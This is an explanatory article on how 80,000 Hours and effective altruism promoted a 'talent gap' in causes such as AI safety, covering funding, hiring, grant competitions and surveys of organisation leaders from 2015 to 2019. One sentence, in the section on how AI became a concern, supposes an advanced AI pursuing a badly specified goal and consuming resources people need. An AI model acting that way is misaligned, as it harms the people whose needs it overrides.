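# The "talent gap" message in effective altruism and the surplus of applicants for AI safety jobs

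## Effective altruism, career advice and AI safety jobs before 2015

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. From about 2015, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the movement's main career adviser, told readers that several of the fields the movement cared about most lacked suitable people more than money. One of those fields was AI safety, the research and policy work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Many capable people applied for jobs, but employers rejected most of them, and some applicants wrote publicly about the experience. The nonprofit later conceded that its phrase for the shortage, "talent gap", had misled readers.

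Much of the early evidence concerns EA organisations, meaning employers whose founders and staff mostly share the movement's aims. Only some of these organisations work on AI safety, so figures for the whole group may be weak evidence about AI safety jobs.

### How AI became one of the movement's concerns

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in the organization's article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) that effective altruism began with people asking how to spend money to do the most good. GiveWell works on that question by researching charities and recommending a few to donors. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a share of their income.

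Some members came to care more about the long-term future. If people living centuries from now count as much as people alive today, and there could be vastly more of them, even a small cut in the chance of human extinction might outweigh a large benefit in the present. Oxford philosophers were already studying such dangers. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there in 2005, and Toby Ord, the founder of Giving What We Can, was one of its researchers. The institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that supports the movement's groups and conferences, according to *Nick Bostrom has/had a position (Founder) at Future of Humanity Institute*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of connections between people and organisations.

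FHI at first treated AI as one danger among several. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of humanity's extinction or permanent ruin) in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew too long. It became a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which sold widely in 2014.

80,000 Hours compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* page. AI risk did well on importance and neglectedness but less clearly on tractability. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), which GiveWell labelled a shallow overview, explains why. The main worry was that a very capable system might pursue a badly specified goal to the letter and consume resources people need to live. Few researchers were working on the problem, and few of those had much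 expertise in machine learning. On tractability, GiveWell granted that nobody could know in advance whether research would reduce the danger. The largest risks were probably decades away, so later researchers who understood them better might do the work that mattered. GiveWell still thought the stakes justified preparing.

### The places that employed AI safety researchers

In 2014 almost all AI safety work happened at two institutes, FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts their combined spending that year at $1.75 million, and the whole field's spending in 2015 at about $3.3 million. The estimate covers only groups that set out to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines and leaves out mainstream computer science that might have been relevant. GiveWell's overview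 lists a higher figure, about $1 million a year for each institute, but FHI also studied other risks and AI Impacts tried to count only the AI share.

MIRI was the older of the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum. It worked mostly on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoning system would behave. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) counts one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015. Its *2015 in review* (2016) reports six by the end of 2015.

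FHI was no bigger in its early years, with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg names two technical AI safety hires before *Superintelligence* came out, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Companies formed safety teams later. AI Impacts guesses that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had just joined.

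MIRI, the largest research group in the field, hired two research fellows in 2014 and four in 2015. In a field that small, a severe shortage of people might have meant only a handful of unfilled jobs.

Funding for AI safety was growing faster than the number of jobs. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, to distribute to researchers. GiveWell reported that the institute received more than 300 applications requesting a total of nearly $100 million, about ten times what Musk had given. The number of applications doesn't show how many were good.

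The other large source of funding was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It grew out of GiveWell and advised Good Ventures, a foundation with several billion dollars to spend. Todd thought it might eventually give away as much as $8 billion to whichever causes looked best, possibly including AI safety. In 2015 its grants across all causes still totaled only tens of millions of dollars.

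### Earning to give

Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in July 2011. The name refers to the length of a working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism incubated the organisation. In *The history of 80,000 Hours*, Todd remembers the first office as a balcony open to a college dining hall, very noisy at mealtimes. 80,000 Hours published research on careers and advised people one to one.

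Its best-known idea was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The alternative was direct work, or working on a problem oneself. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Earning to give*, a page from an online glossary of the movement's ideas, suggests testing whether the donor could earn enough to fund at least one charity worker as competent as the donor.

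The full argument appears in a philosophy journal. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate, Sophie, with two job offers. She can work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country on $50,000 a year, or take a lucrative job at $150,000 and give away two thirds of it. She lives on $50,000 either way. MacAskill gives four reasons to prefer the second job:

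- Her $100,000 pays for two charity workers, where otherwise the charity would have had only Sophie.
- She can send the money to the best charity she knows of, whereas a job ties her to whichever charity made the offer. He cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one.
- She can redirect her donations if she changes her mind about which cause matters most. Changing profession is much harder.
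- If she turns the charity job down, someone else will do it nearly as well. If she turns down the life of a donor, nobody is likely to donate in her place.

MacAskill then supposes that a typical graduate could fund two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one that would have hired her, and that half the good she would have done in the charity job would have happened without her. On those guesses, she does 40 times as much good by donating as by taking the job (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5).

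Donating is also open to almost anyone with a good salary. 80,000 Hours (2015) explained in a July blog post how earning to give had come to overshadow the rest of its advice. The organisation had led with the idea in its early marketing, it was simpler and more memorable than the alternatives, and journalists liked the controversy. By then the advisers no longer thought it right for most people. In a straw poll, four staff members were asked what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, should aim to earn to give for the long term. They answered 10, 15, 15 and 20 per cent. The question was about careers in general and did not mention AI safety. A follow-up post, *Should you switch away from earning to give*, reported that despite the idea's fame, only 10 per cent of the people keen enough to attend EA Global, the movement's main conference, had earning to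 give as their long-term plan.

### Replaceability

The last of MacAskill's four reasons, replaceability, became a topic in its own right in career advice. Replaceability is the extent to which someone nearly as good would do a job if the person hired did not. 80,000 Hours usually illustrates it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, the hospital would have hired another surgeon and most of those patients would have lived anyway, so her real contribution is only the additional lives she saved compared with that other surgeon.

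The difference Sophie makes by taking the job depends on how good the next candidate is. MacAskill supposed that she would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, so taking the job would save one extra life a week. If the replacement would save only five, she would save five extra, and if the charity could find nobody else, she would save ten extra. MacAskill assumed that there were many applicants, since jobs in the charity sector are, as he put it, highly competitive.

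By July 2015, 80,000 Hours thought people were relying too heavily on the idea of replaceability. Its post *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points to three complications. The employer might hire nobody else at that salary. The top candidate may be much better than the runner-up, and organisations often reported great difficulty in hiring. The runner-up can also do good elsewhere, which starts a chain of effects that nobody can trace very far. The post recommends that applicants ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them.

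The practical question for a job seeker in AI safety was whether another strong candidate would otherwise fill the job. If so, taking it adds little and a donation looks better. But if nobody else is suitable, taking the job adds more and a donation may achieve less, because Sophie's money can pay for two more workers only if there are two more to hire.

### Talent-constrained and funding-constrained

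Effective altruists have a term for each of these two situations. Effective Altruism Concepts explains the terms with two imaginary organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year, enough to pay for more people, but has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has less than $1 million, which only just covers its current costs. Several able people have written to B asking for work, but it cannot afford to hire any of them.

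An organisation is talent-constrained if one more suitable worker would help it more than extra money equal to that worker's salary. It is funding-constrained if money is the main thing that limits its progress. Most organisations are somewhere between the two. Todd's 2015 article gives a more formal definition, which applies to whole causes and to particular kinds of talent.

The description of A leaves out how many people applied. There could have been three applicants or three hundred, as long as A judged none of them suitable.

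The AI safety institutes provide real examples of both kinds. Sandberg calls FHI's first years a funding-constrained period, in which researchers took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. MIRI at the start of 2014 looked more like A. It had a list of open problems and very few people to work on them, and during the year its director, Luke Muehlhauser, chose to prioritize recruiting over fundraising. MIRI did attract interest. By March 2015 around 85 people had attended at least one workshop run by its volunteer groups, and about 25 promising researchers had confirmed that they were interested in, and free for, an introductory workshop that summer. Muehlhauser counted "several" researchers as plausible hires over the next year or two.

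MIRI's research programme grew more slowly in 2014 than Muehlhauser had wanted, and he attributed this mostly to a lack of staff to run new recruitment efforts. More money might have paid for such staff, but only if MIRI could find them. In an organisation of that size, it is hard to separate a shortage of money from a shortage of staff.

### Why readers believed the advisers

In 2015, a student had few ways to find out whether AI safety needed more people. The field consisted of two small institutes and some newer ones, and it was too small and new for an ordinary careers service to know much about it. 80,000 Hours, which had grown up in the same Oxford network as FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, knew the people who ran the field. Todd's account of which skills were scarce drew on conversations with leaders in each field. The first reason given in the July post on earning to give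 for the change of view was that EA organisations generally reported a greater shortage of talent than of money.

The advisers also had a record of correcting themselves in public. They had made their name with earning to give and were now telling most readers to do something else, so they were not just defending their brand. In its post on replaceability, 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting the idea in a misleadingly simple way and for being slow to clear up the confusion. It worried that this had put some people off jobs in high-impact organisations. Readers who had turned down such a job for that reason were now being told that they would probably have made more difference there than they had thought.

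There were also less obvious reasons for caution. The claim that employers lacked people came mainly from employers, who gain from a larger pool of applicants whatever happens to those they reject. 80,000 Hours was also an EA organisation that hired from the same pool. The employers' reports were milder than the slogan they later contributed to. When 80,000 Hours informally surveyed organisations at EA Global in 2015, they described themselves on average as only slightly more short of people than of money, and the survey covered EA organisations in general.

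In his July post, MacAskill regretted how he had presented earning to give, because he had not foreseen how firmly the idea would stick or how often people would mistake 80,000 Hours for a campaign to promote it. The message replacing it, that good causes needed people more than money, was just as short and easy to remember, so it could stick in the same way.

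## The 2015 argument that AI safety lacked people more than money

By the summer of 2015, the staff of 80,000 Hours thought that about 15 per cent of altruistic graduates should earn to give for the long term. Wildeford (2015), who then went by Hurford, argued for 50 per cent and perhaps as much as 80 in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He started from the Against Malaria Foundation, which had two full-time staff and could use about $5 million more, or $2.5 million per employee. In a survey of the movement, people earning to give donated $9,500 a year on average, so it would take 263 of them to supply what one employee there could spend. Wildeford discounted this result heavily because few charities can use so much money per employee. MIRI, for example, grows by hiring, so it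 needs only about one more salary in donations for each new employee.

Someone from 80,000 Hours replied in the comments that Wildeford had picked the charities most in need of money and then found that they needed money. The commenter thought the world probably lacked talent more than funding, "if that question makes sense".

Benjamin Todd made the full argument in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, which 80,000 Hours published on 27 November 2015. He called the movement's focus on money one of its more serious mistakes. GiveWell looks for charities that can use donations, so anyone who starts from its recommendations will conclude that most people should donate. Todd wrote that someone who started from the Future of Humanity Institute would conclude the opposite, because FHI did not need much extra money.

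### Todd's definition of a talent gap

Todd applied the test for a talent-constrained organisation to whole causes, considering one type of talent, X, at a time. A cause is constrained by X if a paid worker with X would advance it much more than a donation the size of her salary would.

Suppose twenty researchers work in a field on $100,000 a year each, and together they produce 100 useful results a year. If one more researcher of the same kind joins and a donor covers her salary, the field produces 104. If the donor instead gives the existing researchers $100,000 for equipment and assistants, the field produces 101. The extra researcher adds four times as much as the extra money, so the field is constrained more by a lack of that kind of researcher than by a lack of money.

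Todd also gives a version for economists in terms of elasticity, the percentage change in output that follows a 1 per cent change in an input. In the invented field, one more researcher increases the number of researchers by 5 per cent and output by 4 per cent, an elasticity of 0.8. An extra $100,000 increases the $2 million salary bill by 5 per cent and output by 1 per cent, an elasticity of 0.2. A cause is talent-constrained when the elasticity for talent is much higher than the elasticity for the money that would pay for it.

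Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so Todd suggested asking the leaders of a field how they would trade money against hires. 80,000 Hours had asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two professors named figures in the millions. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd said the figures were high because the best researchers produce far more than others for roughly the same pay. 80,000 Hours went on to ask EA organisations similar questions.

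A field with one unfilled job could meet this definition as easily as a field with a thousand. Whether a field meets it also depends heavily on the choice of X. Suppose a recent graduate in the invented field needs so much supervision that she adds only half a result a year. The $100,000 would add more than she does, so the field is short of experienced researchers but not of graduates.

### The case for AI safety

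Todd thought that most of the causes the movement supported already lacked people more than money, even after allowing for replaceability. AI safety was one of his examples. His case for it takes up a single paragraph, which makes these claims:

- FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a similar institute in Cambridge, had recently raised large academic grants for safety research. They might not be able to fill all the positions with talented researchers.
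- On top of Elon Musk's $10 million, Open Philanthropy had given the Future of Life Institute $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining high-quality proposals needed.
- Todd knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety researchers but did not think there were enough talented ones.
- The skills take many years to acquire and few people were interested in the research, so even higher salaries would not help much.
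- Some funders doubted that the research could make progress at all. What they needed was for somebody to show that it could, and earlier attempts to do so had brought in much more money.

Anyone could check the gifts from Musk and Open Philanthropy and, with more effort, the academic grants. Todd guessed that the two institutes would struggle to fill their posts. He gave no source for his claim about training times, although it is plausible for a field that hardly existed five years earlier. He also didn't name the funders who he said were holding back for lack of researchers, so readers had to take his word for what they thought. This was the most important part of his case, because large gifts alone don't show that money was going unspent for lack of people. The paragraph contains no figures for vacancies or applicants.

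In August, a commenter who recruited for MIRI, an AI safety organization, had written under Wildeford's post that MIRI found it harder to find top mathematicians who were excited about its approach than to raise money. This supports Todd, but the recruiter argued that more reliable funding would also help MIRI find people. It could run seminars at Berkeley and Stanford, hire researchers to spend much of their time recruiting, and start a second team with a different research approach, which would let it hire from a wider pool. The recruiter also pointed out that MIRI's salaries were well below those in industry. On this view, the shortage of people was partly a shortage of money, and it was "potentially harmful" to sort causes by which of the two they lacked. The 80,000 Hours commenter agreed that many causes lack both. So did Todd in November, but he still put AI safety among the causes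 that mainly lacked people.

### What the first large grant competition showed

The Future of Life Institute's competition is the best test of Todd's paragraph, because Open Philanthropy wrote about it in detail. The institute planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's gift in the first round. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications and found that this would not cover all the good ones. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so the institute could fund every proposal its review panel considered among the strongest. The institute funded 37 projects, or about one applicant in eight.

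So the competition was short of money, but only by about $1.2 million. Once Open Philanthropy contributed that amount, the competition had run out of top proposals, as Todd said.

The supply of good proposals also depended partly on money. The institute told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason some leading institutions withdrew strong proposals. In a follow-up, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy said its staff were surprised by how little many of the projects cost. The average budget was around $60,000 a year, less than they would expect one graduate student to cost.

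The follow-up also assessed the roughly eight of the 37 projects that had been below the funding bar before Open Philanthropy's grant. After a year, six seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Extra money was therefore still funding reasonable research in the summer of 2015, which counts against the claim that AI safety lacked people *rather than* money.

Few of the 37 projects strongly impressed Open Philanthropy. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the competition and later joined Open Philanthropy, considered four of them particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. These were rough judgements, as nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers describing their existing work as AI safety to win grants.

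Todd had anticipated this worry in a footnote. He imagined a funder paying ordinary computer scientists who do not care about existential risk to study the dangers of AI. The funder can't easily tell from day to day whether they are making progress, and the researchers may not be able to guess which questions the funder thinks most important. In practice, he argued, only people who care deeply about the subject are worth hiring, even if others are talented. Todd called this argument especially uncertain. If it is right, AI safety lacked people who had both research ability and that motivation.

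Most of the competition's money went to academics who already had posts and wanted funding for a project. A student who hoped to be hired by FHI or MIRI could not learn much about their chances from the competition's success rate.

### The forecast for the next two to five years

Todd expected the imbalance to grow. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in a couple of years, because many of them had only just started well-paid careers. Open Philanthropy planned to increase its grants to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Donations from the public to other groups in the movement were also growing rapidly.

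Todd's calculation for Open Philanthropy assumed $8 billion invested at 5 per cent, which would earn $400 million a year. To use up the fund over 40 years, it would have to spend another $200 million a year. Adding the two gives too high a figure, because the fund would earn less as it shrank. A constant annual payment that emptied the fund in 40 years would be about $466 million, which still fits Todd's conclusion of "well over" $400 million a year.

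He knew of nothing that would increase direct work as quickly. Newcomers might arrive once they saw that money was available, but it would take time to involve them, make sure they had the right skills and trust them enough to fund them. Organisations would also need time to build the capacity to employ them.

Todd thought money would remain easier to find than people in the longer run, though he warned that this part was more speculative. Effective altruism had a good record of attracting rich outsiders and appealed to people in finance and technology who could earn a lot. Any donor can fill a funding gap once somebody identifies it, whereas a trusted team takes years to build.

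Todd's forecast covered the whole movement, and he did not estimate how much of the $8 billion would go to AI safety or how many researchers the field could employ. He counted slow growth in organisations' capacity as a reason to expect a greater shortage of talent. But if money and applicants both grow faster than organisations can hire, some money will go unspent while applicants with the right skills cannot find jobs.

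People could also make the forecast wrong by acting on it, because it appeared on a website they used to choose careers. MacAskill raised this risk the following August in *Should you switch away from earning to give*. He noted that people in the movement were already changing their plans, so even if too many were earning to give in 2016, that might no longer be true in two years. He would not be very surprised if the advisers switched within a few years to emphasising how short of money they were. He was thinking mainly of community-building organisations, the area he knew best. Whether the forecast proved right depended largely on what happened to the movement's big donors after 2020.

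### The exception for farm animals, and the drawbacks Todd saw

Todd's main exception among effective altruism's causes was ending factory farming. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators, which researches and recommends animal charities, had told him that vegan advocacy groups had many enthusiastic volunteers but could not afford to hire them. Todd concluded that the cause lacked money more than people, except for people with the potential to lead it or come up with new approaches.

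Here, his evidence was a surplus of willing people. AI safety also had people who wanted to help and had no job in the field, but for that cause he considered only those with the skills to do the research, and there were few of them. Both approaches are defensible, but they can give different answers for the same cause.

He also raised three objections to his own advice. Only people with certain skills can fill a talent gap, while anyone can help to fill a funding gap. A new worker's impact is harder to demonstrate than a donation's, because a charity can run a randomised trial of a standard programme but not of a single career. And a person who is only 30 per cent altruistic can give away 30 per cent of her income, but will rarely find a way to spend 30 per cent of her working time on a cause.

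Todd accepted all three. He thought they explained why the movement had been right to start with funding gaps, and that its most enthusiastic members should now move on.

### How the skill set dropped out of the message

The warning that AI safety job seekers most needed is in the first objection, far down a long post in a section about reasons to disagree. The title mentions "talent gaps" without specifying whose talent, and the conclusion is that more people should move from earning to give into direct work. A reader who knew only the title could reasonably think that good causes needed able people in general.

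Todd's list of the skills needed in AI safety included those of researchers, and of managers and operations staff for the research institutes. He based his list for EA organisations in general partly on a survey of 15 leaders and on a series of interviews, *Working at EA Organizations*, in which MIRI was the only AI safety group among seven employers. He added that every role at an EA organisation required "an effective altruist mindset". Most 80,000 Hours readers already had that, so the condition would not have put many of them off.

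A shortened version of Todd's claim soon circulated on its own. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, cites his post for the statement that the most promising causes tend to be talent-constrained rather than funding-constrained. This is close to what he wrote but omits the type of talent, which his definition requires. 80,000 Hours has since added notices to the post, the first in 2019, to say that the term caused confusion. When Todd restated the forecast on the EA Forum in 2021, he described a shortage of skills for the roles needed to spend the money, which is a much narrower claim.

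### "The world desperately needs AI strategists"

From 2016 the advisers repeated the message specifically about AI. MacAskill's August post mostly defended earning to give, but it made an exception for AI safety. Its advice, which assumed a job offer from an AI lab, was that someone who cared about the problem should perhaps take the job even over a great one in quantitative trading.

In June 2017, 80,000 Hours published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, a career guide by Miles Brundage, a researcher at FHI. The guide recommends this work, the study of how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, as one of the most promising ways to contribute to the world "for the right person". It links to an interview with Brundage, the first episode of the organisation's podcast, titled "The world desperately needs AI strategists. Here's how to become one."

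The conversation itself was more cautious. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, asked whether policy jobs at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI were extremely competitive. Brundage called them "pretty competitive", like anything related to AI. Wiblin said he often met very able people who wanted to work on the topic, but few groups were hiring. Brundage named several more institutes and suggested that people who could not find the right job should work in a neighbouring field until more jobs opened up. When Wiblin asked for a vacancy he wished somebody would fill, Brundage named a policy researcher post at DeepMind.

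Brundage expected jobs in AI policy to grow as they had in technical AI safety. About three years earlier, he recalled, some graduate students had avoided technical safety because they feared there would be no jobs. By 2017 universities were advertising postdoctoral posts and the top labs were hiring. So the title may well have been right about what the world needed, but listeners who took it as a description of the job market in 2017 would have been mistaken.

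Carrick Flynn, who handled recruitment for FHI's work on AI strategy, was blunter that year. In a passage that the blogger agent18 quoted in 2020, Flynn said the field was stuck because its research questions were tangled and poorly defined, and because it had too little "institutional capacity to absorb and utilize new researchers effectively". FHI wanted a few people who were exceptionally good at turning vague problems into questions that others could study. Most other people would have to wait until those few had made progress. This was a talent gap in Todd's sense, but the field had hardly any openings.

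### Different gaps in different causes

By 2018 members of the movement were arguing about whether it lacked talent or money. Spartz (2018) thought that both sides were right about different causes. In her post of 20 May, *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps*, she tried to quantify each gap.

| Cause | People missing | Money missing |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | About 10 | Large, about $86 million |
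| Animal rights | 100 or more | Depends on whether a donor agrees with the main funder |
| Artificial intelligence | About 50 | Small |
| Organisations that support the movement itself | About 20 | Depends on whether a donor agrees with the main funder |

Filling the funding gap in global poverty would take 1,720 people earning to give, each donating $50,000 a year. In AI, by contrast, Spartz thought that most projects were very well funded and that many had turned large funders away. The projects still needed researchers and operations staff.

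Her figures support Todd's claim about AI safety, but they also show that most readers had little chance of filling the gap. If the estimate of 50 was about right, 50 suitable people would have closed it. Spartz was less sure of that number than of any other and gave no breakdown for it. One commenter replied that a gap of 50 was large if the whole AI safety community had only about 50 members. Another said that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which also worked on AI, was short of money.

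The table also shows the largest shortage of people in animal rights, where Todd had seen the clearest shortage of money. A comment under the post quotes Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animal welfare. He said in September 2017 that the field had lacked money until Open Philanthropy began funding it eighteen months to two years earlier. A single funder had changed the field's main shortage from money to people within about two years of Todd's post. The same could presumably happen in AI safety, in either direction.

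Todd replied to Spartz two days after her post. He agreed that each cause has different needs and that it is clearer to name particular types of talent. AI safety, for instance, was very short of people with deep expertise in machine learning. But he explained that when 80,000 Hours called the movement more talent-constrained than funding-constrained, it typically meant that committed effective altruists could generally do more good through direct work than by earning to give.

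The reply compares two careers for the same person, whereas his definition compares the value of a suitable worker with that of her salary in cash. Someone might well do more good as an AI safety researcher than as a donor, but only if an employer or funder will pay her to do the research.

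## What organisations said a hire was worth, 2016 to 2019

Todd's test for a talent gap depended on how leaders would trade money against staff. 80,000 Hours asked leaders of EA organisations about this trade-off in three yearly surveys from 2016 to 2018, and helped the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) with a fourth in 2019. Some leaders valued one recent hire at more than $10 million. Most of the answers came from EA organisations in general. In each survey from 2017 on, only three to five of the more than 30 respondents came from MIRI and FHI, the two longest-established AI safety institutes.

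### The first survey, in August 2016

Sixteen organisations answered the first survey, according to 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* Four of them (MIRI, FHI, AI Impacts and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) were research groups that studied AI, though not all exclusively. Each organisation rated itself from 1, mainly talent-constrained, to 5, mainly funding-constrained. The average was 2.1, or 1.6 when larger organisations counted for more.

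Ten of the 16 wanted generalist researchers, seven wanted managers and seven wanted web developers. AI researchers were not among the options, but mathematicians and AI researchers came up twice in the open comments.

80,000 Hours also asked how large a donation would make an organisation indifferent between hiring its most recent recruit and not hiring them. Twelve organisations answered. The median was $307,000, and a few very high answers raised the average to $505,000. 80,000 Hours added a correction in March 2017 because the question had not made clear whether the donation was a single payment or an annual one. If respondents meant a single payment, and the recruit stayed for a typical four years, the median was about $77,000 a year.

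Managers said they were shorter of people than of money, yet on average they spent 12 per cent of their time on fundraising and 9 per cent on hiring. 80,000 Hours suggested that managers might not believe the right candidates existed, or might be putting too little effort into finding them. The survey could not show which explanation was right.

### The ratings in 2017 and 2018

The next two surveys were larger and took place mostly at the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting in Oakland, California. In August 2017, 38 people answered and six declined (80,000 Hours, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, 2017). In June 2018, 37 answered and 18 did not (*What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism*, 2018). Respondents now rated the two shortages separately, from 0 to 4, and could choose up to six skills that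 their own organisation, or the movement as a whole, would need.

| | August 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Talent constraint, average out of 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Funding constraint, average out of 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Named machine learning or AI expertise as a need of their own organisation | 9 | 11 |
| Named it as a need of the whole movement | 14 | 19 |

The 2018 article restates the 2017 averages as 2.6 and 1.1, which does not change the conclusion. Organisations felt shorter of people than of money in both years, but many said neither shortage was severe. 80,000 Hours thought these organisations might already be the size they wanted, or might lack something else, such as managers' time.

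In 2017 the most requested skill was good judgement about what matters, followed by generalist research and management. In 2018 operations and management were the most requested. Respondents in both years wanted government and policy experts more often than any other specialists for the movement as a whole, though few wanted them for their own organisation.

The 2017 survey also included a question about applicants, which is better evidence for job seekers. Eighteen people estimated how much more good their organisation would do over three years if its funding doubled, and how much more if its pool of applicants doubled after allowing for quality. The median answers were 28 per cent for funding and 40 per cent for applicants, so leaders thought a better pool would help more than money would. But 80,000 Hours warned that people may have understood a doubling of the applicant pool quite differently.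 Twice as many good applicants for the same few jobs would also mean more rejections.

### What the surveys said about AI safety jobs

In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add certain kinds of people to the community immediately, and eighteen people answered. For someone who could get a job in technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, the median was $2.5 million and the average $3.3 million. For someone who could get a job in AI strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or FHI, the median was $1.4 million and the average just under $4 million.

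Both descriptions begin with "able to get a job", so the respondents were valuing people who could already satisfy some of the most selective employers in the field. Their answers don't show how many applicants could do that. 80,000 Hours found the results hard to interpret because they depended on what each respondent thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money.

Some independent evidence suggests that experienced AI safety researchers were rare. In 2019, Rethink Charity surveyed the movement's members and asked in which fields they had at least three years of work or graduate study. Of the 1,206 people who answered, 103 named machine learning and only 13 named technical AI safety. The field could well have been short of experienced people, even if it had plenty of applicants straight out of university.

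### The price of losing a recent hire

The largest figures came from a question about staff whom organisations had already recruited. The 2018 version asked leaders to imagine that a typical recent hire had to "stop working for you or anyone" for three years, and to say how much money they would need that day to be indifferent to the loss. Leaders answered separately for senior staff, such as a chief executive or director of research, and for junior staff, such as a research assistant or events organiser.

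| | 2017 average | 2017 median | 2018 average | 2018 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior hire | $7.6 million | $1 million | $7.4 million | $3 million |
| Junior hire | $1.2 million | $250,000 | $1.05 million | $450,000 |

The averages mostly reflect a few enormous answers. Without one outlier, the senior average for 2017 falls from $7.6 million to $3.6 million. In 2018, nine of the 27 people who valued a senior hire named $10 million or more, but a tenth of the answers were below about $380,000. The medians are a better guide to what a typical leader thought. (The 2018 article gives somewhat higher averages for 2017, $8.2 million and $1.3 million, and the same medians.)

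The median for a senior hire tripled between the 2017 and 2018 surveys, yet 80,000 Hours described the two years' answers as very similar and took more confidence from the agreement. The wording had also changed. Leaders in 2017 imagined that the person had not been available to hire for a further three years, while those in 2018 imagined losing someone who already worked for them, which is probably more disruptive. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that respondents might have read the 2017 results, so the second survey was not an independent check on the first.

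80,000 Hours warned in the article that it did not have much confidence in these answers. It also told readers who were unsure whether they suited such jobs that there was "huge value in finding out".

### Who answered

80,000 Hours tried to survey every organisation that had full-time staff and founders who identified strongly with effective altruism. It knew the people it surveyed well, and in its articles on the results it offered to help readers find jobs with them. In each of the last three surveys, three respondents were its own staff, and nine to twelve came from 80,000 Hours, CEA (its former incubator) and Open Philanthropy combined.

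Jacy Reese, who took the 2017 survey, objected to calling it a survey of EA leaders. In a comment under 80,000 Hours' forum announcement, he counted about 14 respondents who worked on the movement itself or on choosing between causes, 12.5 on the far future, three on poverty and 1.5 on animals. The halves come from an organisation he split between two causes. Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that the article listed the organisations, so readers could see whose views it described.

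Reese was mainly worried about a ranking of causes in the same survey. The survey's tilt towards the far future is less of a problem for AI safety, since it brings in more of the relevant employers. The bigger problem is that nearly all respondents were valuing their own colleagues, usually after a couple of minutes' thought. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), 80,000 Hours thought it quite likely that the answers were wrong. Leaders might overrate their staff, or want others to value them highly. They might also have answered too low, because a high figure implies that donations achieve little and could put donors off.

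### What the figures leave out

Even if the leaders answered correctly, their figures would describe somebody whom the organisation had already found, trained and learned to trust. Doing all of that for a new recruit takes up senior staff's time. 80,000 Hours defines the value of adding an employee as the extra good the organisation does, minus her salary, the managers' time spent on finding and supervising her, and any other cost of hiring.

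In an invented example, a junior researcher produces work worth $300,000 a year and earns $50,000 a year. Supervising her takes managers' time worth $100,000 a year. If she leaves for three years, her employer loses $900,000 of work but saves $150,000 in salary and $300,000 in managers' time. It would need $450,000 to make up for her absence, which matches the median for a junior hire in 2018.

The employer now considers recruiting a second researcher who is just as good. The search takes a month of senior staff time, worth $100,000, and she produces nothing useful for her first six months. Once trained, the runner-up for the job would produce work worth $280,000 a year, slightly less than hers.

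| Over three years | Keep the present researcher | Hire an equally good one | Hire the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work produced | $900,000 | $750,000 | $700,000 |
| Salary | −$150,000 | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |
| Supervision | −$300,000 | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
| Search | none | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Net value | $450,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |

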